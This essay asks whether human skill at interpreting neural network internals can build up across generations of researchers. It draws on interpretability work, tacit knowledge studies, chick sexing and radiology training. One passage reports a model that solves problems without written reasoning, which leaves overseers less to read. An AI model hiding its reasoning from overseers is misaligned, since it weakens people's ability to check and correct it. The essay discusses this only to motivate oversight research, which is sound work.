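# Can human skill at reading the inside of AI models build up across generations of researchers?

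## What researchers look at inside an AI model, and what the question asks

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal numbers and structure to learn how it produces its outputs. In much of this work, a researcher looks at a display of some small part of a model, such as a sheet of images, a list of text snippets or a diagram with hundreds of nodes, and judges what that part does. "Reading" a network means making such judgements. If good reading depends partly on a trained eye, papers will record researchers' conclusions more fully than the skill used to reach them, and the next researchers may or may not acquire that skill. The question is whether the skill can build up, so that later researchers read networks better than their teachers did because of what their teachers learned.

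### Weights, activations, neurons and features

A neural network is a calculation in many layers. Its weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the values it computes for one input, so they change with every image or sentence. A neuron is a single unit of the calculation. It multiplies the previous layer's activations by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many vision models replaces negative sums with zero. When the result is above zero, researchers say the neuron fires.

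Language models also have neurons, and they handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two main kinds of computation in these models. Attention layers move information from one position in the text to another, and the layers that contain the neurons process the information at a single position.

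Researchers can learn little from a single weight or activation, so they hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the model represents. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) treats a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a combination of neurons in fixed proportions. The simplest case is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier from Google, one neuron detects cars by combining earlier features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part.

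A neuron does not always correspond to a single feature. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. They suspected that the network was spreading more features across its neurons than it had neurons, and they called this superposition. Researchers have usually addressed this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a very large set. Its training balances the error in reconstructing the original activations against a penalty on activity that pushes most features to zero for any given input.

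Researchers now dispute whether the field needed this detour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that he and other researchers had misread the InceptionV1 evidence, and that architectural flaws and weak tools had made the network's later layers look incoherent. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support that view in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of neurons in language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. So a newcomer at the end of 2026 has reason to learn to read both neurons and SAE features.

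### What is on the screen

The simplest display is a set of examples. The researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, records how strongly one unit fires on each, and looks at the inputs that made it fire most strongly. These examples have the great advantage of being real inputs, but anything that tends to accompany the true cause of the firing will also appear in them.

Synthetic images avoid that problem. The software starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to make the unit fire more, so whatever appears in the picture is there because it raised the activation. (Without further constraints the result is mostly fine-grained noise, so the software also blurs or jitters the image as it goes.) But a synthetic image can mislead by showing only one facet of what a unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* (2017) gives an example from a middle layer of InceptionV1.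 The first image for one unit contained eyes and downward-curving edges, and a reader would reasonably have guessed that the unit responded to the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several dissimilar images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, which made fur the better guess. Photographs supported this guess, including one of a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

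In language models, researchers can look at attention patterns. At each token, an attention head (one component of an attention layer) assigns a weight to that token and every earlier one, and gathers information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights can be drawn as a grid. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that it is risky to read a large weight as a sign that one word mattered to another, because each weight multiplies a vector, and a large weight on a very small vector has almost no effect.

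The public website Neuronpedia hosts many pages, each devoted to one SAE feature. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* describes the parts of a page: the text snippets on which the feature is most active, the tokens it makes the model more or less likely to produce next, some statistics, an explanation written by a language model, and a box where visitors can try the feature on their own text. These parts can disagree. On one page, the automatic explanation is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the tokens that the feature promotes are mostly "example", "typical" and "sample", along with words for "example" in other languages. The feature is active on 0.041% of tokens, roughly one in 2,400. It may mark places in technical prose where an example is about to follow, or the explanation may simply be poor, and someone has to read the snippets to decide.

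The most elaborate display is the attribution graph, which shows the steps behind a single output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The nodes of their graph are mainly features active on that prompt, and the arrows show how much each node adds to the next. Even after an algorithm discards the least influential parts, a typical graph has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so interpreting it takes a good deal of human judgement. The researchers labelled features by hand. They sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable. They also grouped features by hand, such as three that responded to "digital" in different contexts, because all that mattered for this prompt was that the word begins with D. The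 result was a simple account in which each of the three words promotes its own initial, and the initials together promote "DAG".

A graph of this kind describes a stand-in for the model, built from features similar to those of an SAE. The stand-in could reach the same answer as the model by a different route, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by reversing the sign of chosen features in the original model. When they did this to the features for a word, the features for its first letter weakened, as expected from the graph. Across their prompts, the results mostly agreed with the graphs.

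A newer kind of display takes less visual skill to read because it consists of ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to put an activation into words and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from those words. Researchers still need to check whether the sentences are true of the model.

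### One reading from start to finish

The best-documented reading of a single unit is of neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies it along with nine related neurons.

The paper begins with a synthetic image. The authors warn that "reading feature visualizations is a bit of a skill" and that the pictures can disorient people who have not spent time with them. They then describe what a practised reader notices, mainly an arc at a particular tilt. The colours on its two sides are bright and opposite in hue, which suggests that the neuron responds more when colour changes across the boundary. Small lines also stick out at right angles to the arc, an effect they call combing. From these details they hypothesise that the neuron detects curves in one orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture.

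The photographs that most excite the neuron fit the hypothesis that it detects curves, but many of them show clocks, so a clock detector would produce much the same list. To separate the two explanations, the researchers traced which neurons in the previous layer had driven the response to each photograph and turned that pattern back into an image. The resulting images highlighted the curves.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired on each. The groups separated cleanly by activation, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's total output over the image collection, and the neuron fired on many images that Cammarata had marked as having no curve. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they traced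 the responses, they often found faint curves that Cammarata had missed, partly because hours of staring at arcs had given him afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but it uses one view of the neuron to excuse a mismatch in another, and a sceptic could fairly ask for stronger evidence.

The drawn shapes come closer to that. Suppose the neuron responds to anything with the right tilt. Then a sharp corner should excite it about as much as an arc, and the curve hypothesis is wrong. The researchers drew arcs and corners by computer, varying their orientation and how sharply they bent. Arcs at the expected tilt drove the neuron as far as 24 standard deviations above its average. Corners had a weaker effect, which grew steadily as the researchers rounded them off. (The same drawings revealed that barely visible changes to an arc could shift the response by several standard deviations, so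 the detector is a fragile one.)

The weights also support this reading. Olah and colleagues plotted the weights that connect an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one of the same orientation, and the positive weights form a curve. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this understanding to build a network whose weights they set by hand. Its artificial curve neurons respond much as the learned ones do over a range of sizes and orientations, which would be unlikely if the reading were badly wrong.

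The researchers expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. Yet they also report that they "understood the basics of curves at our first glance at them". That first impression looks like skill, but nobody could have known it was right without the months of checking. Other units are harder to classify. Neuron 406 in the next layer looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd secondary responses, but the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers acknowledge that calling this a curve or a tilted circle is a judgement call.

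### Four things that could grow

A researcher generation is a cohort that learned the work mainly from the cohort before it. In interpretability, a generation takes a few years to form. Olah began tracing how InceptionV1's neurons work in 2018, and Cammarata took over and extended the work. By 2025, participants in a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic were leading the project that released attribution-graph software to the public, according to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Transmission means that a skill passes from people who have it to people who do not. Accumulation also requires that later cohorts can do more than earlier ones, as a result of what the earlier ones learned.

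Published findings, tools and terms have accumulated. Neuronpedia, for example, offers a search over more than 50 million features and similar objects, and the terms "polysemantic", "superposition" and "combing" all come from the work on InceptionV1. Human skill is separate from these, and means a person's ability to judge an unfamiliar display correctly.

Researchers could accumulate findings, tools and names without getting better at reading networks. Someone who has read *Curve Detectors* knows what ten neurons do but may be unable to interpret an eleventh. A better tool can also improve results without any change in the user's skill. *Curve Detectors* had noted gaps in the range of orientations that the neurons covered, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that researchers using SAEs found additional detectors that fill such gaps. That advance came from the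 tool and is not evidence that anyone had become better at reading neurons. Two people can also share the word "polysemantic" and disagree about which neurons it describes. Conversely, a small group might become very good at reading networks and publish little.

A direct test would be to give researchers from different cohorts the same tools and the same unfamiliar displays, in cases where the correct answer is known independently of anyone's judgement. Even if the later cohort clearly did better, the field might have attracted more talented people by then, without skill having accumulated.

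The answer matters for people's ability to check AI systems, because the easier ways of checking may be getting worse. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which leaves less for an overseer to read. Lindsey adds that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what was happening inside a model when it acted. If skill builds up, each generation of researchers should be better at this checking than the last. Otherwise, they will depend more and more on tools, some of them AI models, whose mistakes they may struggle to notice.

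The case for accumulation rests on six premises:

1. Reading a network is partly a skill. A good reader draws on something that written instructions do not fully convey, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins discussed under the name of tacit knowledge.
2. Practice improves it, in accuracy as well as in speed and confidence.
3. People who have the skill can teach it to newcomers.
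4. Each generation keeps more than it loses as people leave and methods fall out of use.
5. Skill gained on today's models works on later ones, which depends in part on whether different networks learn the same features.
6. People go on practising it, even once AI models can do much of the reading.

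## Tacit knowledge: what cannot be written down and what has not been

When people say that a skill cannot be put into words, it is sometimes only because nobody has tried very hard. If researchers could write down what a good reader of networks knows but haven't, better papers would let the skill build up much as findings do. If they can't write it down, the skill has to pass from person to person, and the field may lose it when a few people leave.

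### Polanyi's X-ray student

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, argues in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that even the most formal science depends on skills that scientists cannot fully describe. His usual example was riding a bicycle. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he says that he knows how to ride one but cannot tell anyone how he keeps his balance.

A cyclist stays up by steering through a series of small curves. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of each must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it doesn't help. In *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?*, Tsoukas (2002) explains why, using Polanyi's distinction between focal and subsidiary awareness. Someone hammering a nail has focal awareness of the nail and only subsidiary awareness of the handle pressing on their palm. Pianists who shift their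 attention from the music to their fingers start to stumble. A rule therefore becomes useful only after a person has absorbed it so well that they no longer attend to it.

Polanyi's example closest to interpretability is a medical student learning to diagnose lung disease from X-rays. At first the student sees the shadows of the heart and ribs with "a few spidery blotches between them", and suspects the experts of making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to forget the ribs and see the lungs. Eventually scars, old infections and signs of acute disease stand out. Polanyi thought apprentices learn such things by trusting a master and copying how the master works, and that they pick up rules the master doesn't know.

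Polanyi's story is a description, not an experiment. If the experts had been making things up, a trusting student might still have ended the course seeing the same rich detail with the same confidence. Radiologists can sometimes find out from surgery, or from how an illness develops, whether they were right. Where nobody knows the answer, the story can't show whether a student has learned to see what is there or only to agree with the experts.

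*Personal Knowledge* also conflates two claims. "We cannot tell" may mean that nobody can state the knowledge, or that stating it does not give the listener the skill. Polanyi imagines a thousand thin cross-sections of a human body and grants that they would fully determine how the organs fit together. He says a person who knew only the slices would still lack the surgeon's grasp of the arrangement. That is probably true, but it illustrates only the second claim, since the slices record all the information and the person lacks the ability to use it.

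### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins, who has spent much of his career among physicists, later sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds by whether anyone could make it explicit. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* illustrates them with examples from medicine.

Relational tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of how people happen to deal with each other. A doctor who is running late fails to notice that a patient is annoyed, but the patient could have said so. Somatic tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of the limits of the human body. If a rash depends on slight changes in skin temperature and antibody levels, the patient cannot tell exactly when it began, though a machine that measured both might. Collective tacit knowledge depends on social judgements that shift with the context. Any written procedure for diagnosing rashes relies on people knowing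 when a rash is worth a visit to the doctor, which varies between cultures.

The three kinds of tacit knowledge can be told apart by what it would take to write them down. Relational knowledge would need only a franker expert or a better question. Somatic knowledge would need someone to first measure something that the expert uses without perceiving it, and a learner given the result may still need practice. With collective knowledge, every written rule would call for a further judgement about whether it applies, and Collins holds that no amount of writing would capture it fully. Experts can't tell from their own impressions which kind they have, because all three feel the same to them.

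In one illustration, Henry doubted that a machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing its shape, colour and position. Image classifiers now do a good deal of this sort of work, but nobody wrote the rule down for them either. They learned it from examples, so their success counts against Collins's view of machines more than against his view of writing.

### Lasers and sapphire

Collins developed these ideas by studying physicists who were trying to copy each other's work. In 1971 he interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced the year before. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already made the simplest version could make another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working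 one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked with one.

In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives a simple reason why some of the lasers failed. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then so long that it had too much inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current), and the laser would not work. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. A paper could have explained this in one sentence, but nobody knew that it needed saying.

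The experts were also wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to meet this standard could not do it. Another British group, which filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American group, which used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both succeeded completely.

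Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. Some laboratories saw each other as rivals and would answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article never contains enough information for anyone else to do the work. The study is good evidence that papers failed to transfer the skill, but weaker evidence that they could not have done so.

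The sapphire study involves less secrecy and more craft. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire had a quality factor, or Q, of up to 400 million at room temperature. Q measures how slowly an object's ringing fades after it is struck, and physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. Western laboratories kept getting much lower values. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how a team in Glasgow finally obtained a high value in June 1999, working alongside a Russian visitor whom Collins calls Checkhov.

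The experimenters hang a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, set it ringing and record how the vibration dies away. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the sapphire seem worse than it is. From Checkhov the Glasgow team learned to use a much shorter thread, and to pump the chamber for only half as long on exploratory runs so that they could fit in more of them. They also learned patience. When several runs gave the same Q, they had been inclined to believe it, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. The thread needed a trace of grease as well, and Checkhov sometimes ran it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. (Some of the Glasgow team turned out to have better skin for this than others.)

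The Moscow group had already recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, in its own book. The book also included a diagram with a very short thread, which a reader could easily take as only schematic. But it did not convey how much grease to use or how much care to take. One Glasgow experimenter judged the grease by looking at the band it left on the crystal, and could say only that there was a feel for it. Collins thinks that people have to point at such things and that photographs would not be enough, though he offers no test of this. Contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary, since an Australian group briefly reported reproducing the result independently in July 1999.

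Collins suggests that papers report how hard the work was, by stating how many runs the first success took and how many a new sample takes now. Interpretability researchers could do the same with little effort by reporting how many neurons or features they tried to read before the one in the paper, and how many explanations they gave up on. *Curve Detectors* does a little of this by reporting how far the work overran.

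The physicists could check their skill much more easily than people who read networks can. A laser either works or it doesn't, and nearly every mistake in measuring Q pushes the value down, so a high value is a sign of skill. Collins contrasts this with cases where scientists disagree about the right result. They then need competent experimenters to settle the result, but can only tell who is competent by who gets the right result, a circle he calls the experimenters' regress. Reading a network is often closer to this, because a careless reader usually comes away with a plausible story rather than nothing.

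### Sexing chicks from an instruction sheet

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females within hours of hatching. Professional sexers handle about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, and look at each for less than half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. This looks like a good candidate for a visual skill that cannot be put into words.

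The psychologist Irving Biederman had puzzled over a published set of pictures of chick genitals on and off for almost two decades without finding the difference between males and females. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked an expert, Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He circled the part that mattered in each picture, a bump about the size of a pinhead. Knowing where to look, the researchers saw that the bump was usually convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. Some sexers had been calling males "round" and females "pointy", but none of those interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned on live birds, with experts checking their decisions.

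Biederman and Shiffrar then tested the rule on 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks. Each judged the sex of chicks in 18 pictures, half showing males, and later did so again with the same pictures in a different order. Between the two rounds, one group spent about a minute reading a sheet that described where to find the bump and what shapes to look for. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The group without the sheet went from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professionals who averaged 24 years in the job scored 72%.

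The errors are more informative than the averages. Before instruction, how difficult a picture was for novices correlated only weakly with how difficult it was for professionals (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. The novices were now missing mostly the same pictures as the professionals, as one would expect if both groups were using the same cue.

It would be wrong to conclude that a minute's reading is worth 24 years of practice, because the pictures were not the working task. Their author had made them in the 1940s to illustrate rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted the scores by how common each type is, the professionals rose to 84.1% and the instructed novices to 89.8%. But with a live bird, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bump change shape, and one picture made a concave bump look convex, which fooled all five professionals. On live birds,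 the professionals put their own best accuracy at 99.4% on average. The researchers did not expect their novices to come near this on the job, partly because holding and opening the bird is a skill in itself. (They also divided the groups by university rather than at random, though the two began with similar scores.)

The last few percentage points of accuracy are worth a great deal in a hatchery. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to break even and at 90% would have owed 2.6 cents per bird. The professionals estimated that they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95%, and then years to learn the rare types. Biederman and Shiffrar suspected that an album of labelled pictures would have shortened even this later stage, but they didn't test that.

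So the main cue was relational. Carlson could point to it and some of his colleagues had half-described it, but it became a rule only when an outsider asked the right question. This is a problem for Tsoukas, who argues that people can display tacit knowledge in what they do but can never convert it into explicit knowledge. Tsoukas might reply that the sheet works only for readers who can already recognise a round shape and relate a drawing to a bird. That is true, but nearly everyone can do both, so it is no reason to stop writing such sheets. The result shows that an expert's inability to explain a skill is poor evidence that no explanation exists, though it does not prove that every supposedly inexpressible skill has a simple cue behind it.

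Biederman and Shiffrar could do this only because they had the right answers. When chick sexers disagreed about a bird, someone could cut it open to check its sex. Without such answers, an instruction sheet could have taught novices to agree with the professionals, and nobody would have known whether either group was right.

### Which kind is interpretability intuition?

The fullest defence of the trained eye in interpretability is *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay by Olah and Jermyn, two researchers in the field. They argue that a young science should rely more on looking and less on measuring than scientists from mature fields expect. They begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different when plotted. A single number leaves out most of what is in the data. Researchers in a mature field still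 know which numbers they can trust, but interpretability researchers do not yet. Olah and Jermyn criticise papers that report careful measurements of some quantity without establishing that it tracks the property of interest.

Olah and Jermyn describe a mistake their own team made. They were studying a change to the training penalty for sparse autoencoders, and the summary statistics looked promising. When they later looked at the features themselves, they realised that the statistics were misleading.

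Olah and Jermyn also argue more generally that a single number can help researchers choose between two theories if one of them is probably right. But a nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear reactions, and no measurement comparing the listed explanations would have revealed them. Olah and Jermyn think that interpretability is at this stage, with even the idea of a feature in dispute, and that researchers need richer observations to learn which hypotheses to consider.

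To judge whether such an observation is real, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the method and must come from the thing under study. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he didn't need statistics, and it would not have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. They say the same of the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. Their counterexample is the saliency map, a picture meant to highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Some of these maps look richly structured, but most of the structure comes from the original image, so a researcher has to consider every place a pattern could have come from before trusting it.

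This standard is sensible, but it can show that something is there without showing what it is, as Olah and Jermyn accept in the case of the curve weights. Their examples are also famous successes picked with hindsight, so they can't be used to estimate how often striking patterns mean nothing. They do warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with this kind of research.

By Collins's test, a good part of what interpretability researchers might call intuition looks relational. Take spotting an artefact. A researcher who distrusts a striking display usually has a reason that someone could state: the outline came from the photograph, the large attention weight multiplied a tiny vector, or the clocks were there only because clocks have curved edges. A page of such traps, with pictures, would be the equivalent of the chick-sexing sheet, and an album could cover the rarer ones. Some somatic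 skill would remain, since knowing a cue is not the same as noticing it in the four-hundredth display of the day. (Protein crystallographers, who use their own bodies to work out the shapes of molecules, are a stronger case of somatic knowledge.)

Choosing the next experiment takes a mixture of knowledge that cannot be written down and knowledge that nobody has written down yet. The blog Nintil describes planning a large study of ageing in mice, and learning only from conversations that the males of one strain might be too aggressive to share a cage. Papers that used only females had not explained why. Anyone could have written this down, but a newcomer would not have known to ask. Interpretability researchers must know many facts of this sort, such as which layers are not worth studying and which methods fail without obvious signs, and published records of failed attempts would spread them.

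But the choice also depends on what other researchers would find important or convincing, and this keeps changing. "Start with SAE features, because neurons are too muddled" would have been ordinary advice in 2024, but it was contentious by the end of 2026. Written rules go out of date, and people keep up by working alongside others, which is one reason for mentoring. Nintil proposes a large library of recordings of experts doing real work, with the context included, as a middle ground between a rulebook and an apprenticeship. The essay presents this as a hypothesis and offers only indirect evidence, such as people who have learned a language largely from exposure to it.

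The sense that an explanation is too neat is the hardest to classify. Some of it could go into a checklist: looking at inputs that excite the feature weakly as well as strongly, searching for inputs that ought to excite it and don't, and generating several different synthetic images instead of one. These steps would have caught the dog's head that turned out to be fur. Researchers would still have to judge when to become suspicious and when to stop checking, and like the Glasgow team, they can't put into words how much care is enough. The feeling may come from hundreds of half-remembered cases, which would make it somatic, or from a shared standard of proof, which would make it collective.

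A researcher's hunch about a feature may also be no better than a guess. Chick sexers had experts to correct them while they learned, but researchers seldom get clear feedback on their hunches. They could check their judgment by recording their confidence in each explanation before testing it, then counting how often they were right.

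## Perceptual skill: how radiologists learn to see

We don't know from Polanyi's story whether the medical student also became more accurate. Since then, psychologists have tested radiologists on films for which the correct answers were already known. Their experiments bear directly on the first two premises, that reading is partly a skill and that practice makes it more accurate, although they used images of lungs and breasts rather than neural networks.

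### What a trained reader does differently

In 1975 Kundel and Nodine showed experienced radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, too short for the eyes to search a film. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (2022), the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities. That figure alone doesn't measure skill, because a reader who calls every film abnormal will catch all of them. The measure d′ corrects for this by comparing how often a reader reports an abnormality that is there with how often they report one that isn't. Guessing scores 0, and these radiologists scored about 1. On the usual statistical assumptions, someone who scores 1 and catches 70% of abnormalities also raises a false alarm on nearly a third of normal films. The radiologists therefore learned a good deal from a glance, but not enough for a reliable diagnosis.

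Untrained people can also spot some abnormalities at a glance. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* (2019) reports another experiment using 200-millisecond glimpses of chest films. Radiologists detected 64% of the nodules (small round spots that may be early cancers), and people without radiological training detected 49%. Training can explain only the difference, and perhaps not all of it, if people who are already good at spotting visual details are more likely to go into radiology.

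With more time, experts also look in different places than novices. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Grigorian and colleagues, 2019) reviews studies that tracked people's eyes as they read medical images. Experts reach an abnormality sooner and stop at fewer points on the way. Novices spend longer on things that stand out but don't matter, such as the heart when the task is to find lung nodules. In one study of mammograms (breast X-rays), radiologists looked directly at two-thirds of the cancers within the first second.

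The usual explanation is that experts take in the whole image at once, compare it with a stored sense of what is normal, and then look at whatever deviates. Researchers tested this idea by turning mammograms upside down. Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, did equally well with either orientation. Experienced radiologists did better with upright images, and the difference grew with their years of experience, as expected if they had learned how the whole breast normally looks. In another test, Litchfield and colleagues gave radiologists a quarter-second preview of a chest film and then let them search it through a small window that moved with their eyes. The radiologists found no more nodules with the preview than without it, which counts against the explanation. The first impression contains information, but it is less clear that experts need it to guide their search.

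Copying an expert's eye movements is not enough to make someone an expert. In one study that Waite and colleagues describe, radiographers, who take X-rays but don't diagnose from them, moved their eyes much as senior radiologists did. Residents' eye movements differed from the senior radiologists', but residents diagnosed more accurately than the radiographers. Students taught to inspect a film in a fixed order covered more of it but read it no better. Experts don't follow such rules themselves. Radiologists learn to compare the left lung with the right, but they make that comparison with fewer than 4% of their eye movements.

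Experts have an advantage in noticing faint lesions but little or none with obvious ones. In one study, they were more sensitive to nodules than to bullae, air pockets of less medical importance. Experts also think differently about what they notice. *Radiological Expertise and Its Acquisition* (Lesgold, Glaser and colleagues, 1984) describes experts who build a detailed mental picture of the patient's body and put off a decision until they need one. Novices were more likely than experts to keep a bad reading when the patient's history contradicted it.

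Explicit rules are still useful. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* recorded what novices and experts said as they read X-rays of children's elbows. The experts relied more than the novices on overall impressions, but also more on deliberate search and stated rules. Some of these rules concern lines that should run through particular bones, and a novice would be unlikely to discover these rules just by looking at elbow X-rays.

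### A quick climb, with slips

Beginners improve fast. *Early stage of radiological expertise modulates resting-state local coherence* tested interns after one month in an X-ray department, during which each had read at least 767 cases. The researchers judged that the interns had already reached an expert level on the study's recognition task. On a national test that Dutch radiology residents take twice a year, scores on image questions rose by about 17 percentage points in the first year of training. The gain then halved each year, to two points by the end of residency.

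After that, years of experience don't predict accuracy well. Waite and colleagues cite a study that found no difference in detecting nodules and bullae on CT scans among radiologists with 3 to 15 years of experience. In another study, a first-year resident was better at finding nodules than a specialist in chest imaging. They conclude that perceptual skill levels off early, while radiologists are still making many errors. The evidence favors this conclusion, but comparisons between small groups of different people could easily miss a slow improvement.

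Progress may not be steady either. Lesgold and colleagues (1988) compared residents with less than two years of training, residents with more than two, and radiologists with at least five years of practice after residency. The more advanced residents did worse than both of the other groups. The groups were small, so the difference could have come from who happened to be in each one. But Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone (1990) report in *Cognitive and Instructional Theories of Impasses in Learning* that the researchers had unknowingly recruited several people twice, first as junior residents and later as senior ones. These people had gone from correct diagnoses to incorrect ones on the same films.

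Perhaps a learner at this stage is replacing a crude but well-practised way of seeing with a better one that they can't yet use reliably. To find out, Lesgold, Gabrys and Magone tried to produce such setbacks in experiments. They ran 19, many with voice spectrograms, pictures of how the sound frequencies in speech change over time. They got some setbacks and plateaus, but not reliably enough to test any theory of them, and they declined the optional third year of their contract. It would therefore be unwise to tell a struggling trainee that the setback is a normal stage.

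People learned to read simple displays without setbacks, but many never worked out what to look at in realistic ones, even after hours of practice. It is very hard to tell "dig" from "gig" on a spectrogram without examining the vowel, because the mouth is already moving towards the vowel while it makes the consonant. A learner who studies only the part of the picture where the consonant seems to be will miss much of the evidence. The team concluded that such displays are hard because the shapes that look like units are not the units that matter. Attribution graphs may well be hard for the same reason, since one step of a model's computation can be spread over several nodes that sit far apart. If so, newcomers may learn surprisingly little from studying them unless someone points out what to look at.

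### Many short trials

Residents learn mostly by apprenticeship, from whatever cases come in. Waite and colleagues complain that this leaves the most important part of their training unsystematic and its results unmeasured. Perceptual learning modules are an attempt to fix this. Philip Kellman, a psychologist who helped develop them, distinguishes two effects of practice on perception: discovery, which is finding out which differences matter, and fluency, which is picking them up quickly and with little effort.

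A module works on both through repetition. It shows an image, asks the learner to choose a category, gives the right answer at once and moves to the next image. Adaptive modules also use the learner's accuracy and response times to choose the next images. Krasne and colleagues built one to teach medical students to recognise skin disease in microscope images. According to *Hypothetical Abductive Reasoning in Dermatology and Dermatopathology* (2025), the students' diagnostic skill improved significantly and was still there a year later.

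Most later trials have had similar results. Salava and Salmela (2022), in *Perceptual learning modules in undergraduate dermatology teaching*, gave 39 students modules on skin diseases before, during and at the end of a dermatology course. The students became more accurate, faster and more confident, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the modules rather than the course. *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners* (2026), a review, found excellent results for accuracy in all the relevant module studies it gathered. This is encouraging, but researchers may have left failed trials unpublished.

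The same review reports that novices could learn to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, by seeing benign and malignant cases side by side with no instructions. Teaching them the ABCD rule, a standard checklist for suspicious moles, had little effect on their accuracy. The chick-sexing sheet probably succeeded where the ABCD rule didn't because novices using the sheet had to judge only the shape of one small bump. The ABCD rule requires them to judge asymmetry, border, colour and diameter, and someone who has seen few moles needs examples to learn how ragged a border has to be before it counts. Advice to interpretability newcomers such as "be suspicious of explanations that are too neat" is much more like the ABCD rule than like the sheet.

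### Pigeons and cancer slides

Human trainees hear explanations as well as answers, so it is hard to tell which of the two teaches them the skill. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) removed the explanations. Each pigeon saw a microscope image of breast tissue on a touchscreen. After pecking at the image, the bird chose between a blue button and a yellow one, which stood for benign and malignant. A correct choice produced a food pellet. After a wrong choice, the same image came back until the bird got it right.

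Each bird trained on 24 images, with 144 trials a day. Average accuracy rose from 50%, which is chance, to 85% in 15 days. Pigeons can remember more than 1,800 pictures, so the birds could have memorised the images. To test this, the researchers mixed in new images and gave food for either answer on those, to keep the birds from learning during the test. The pigeons scored 85% on the new images and 87% on the familiar ones, so they had learned something about the tissue.

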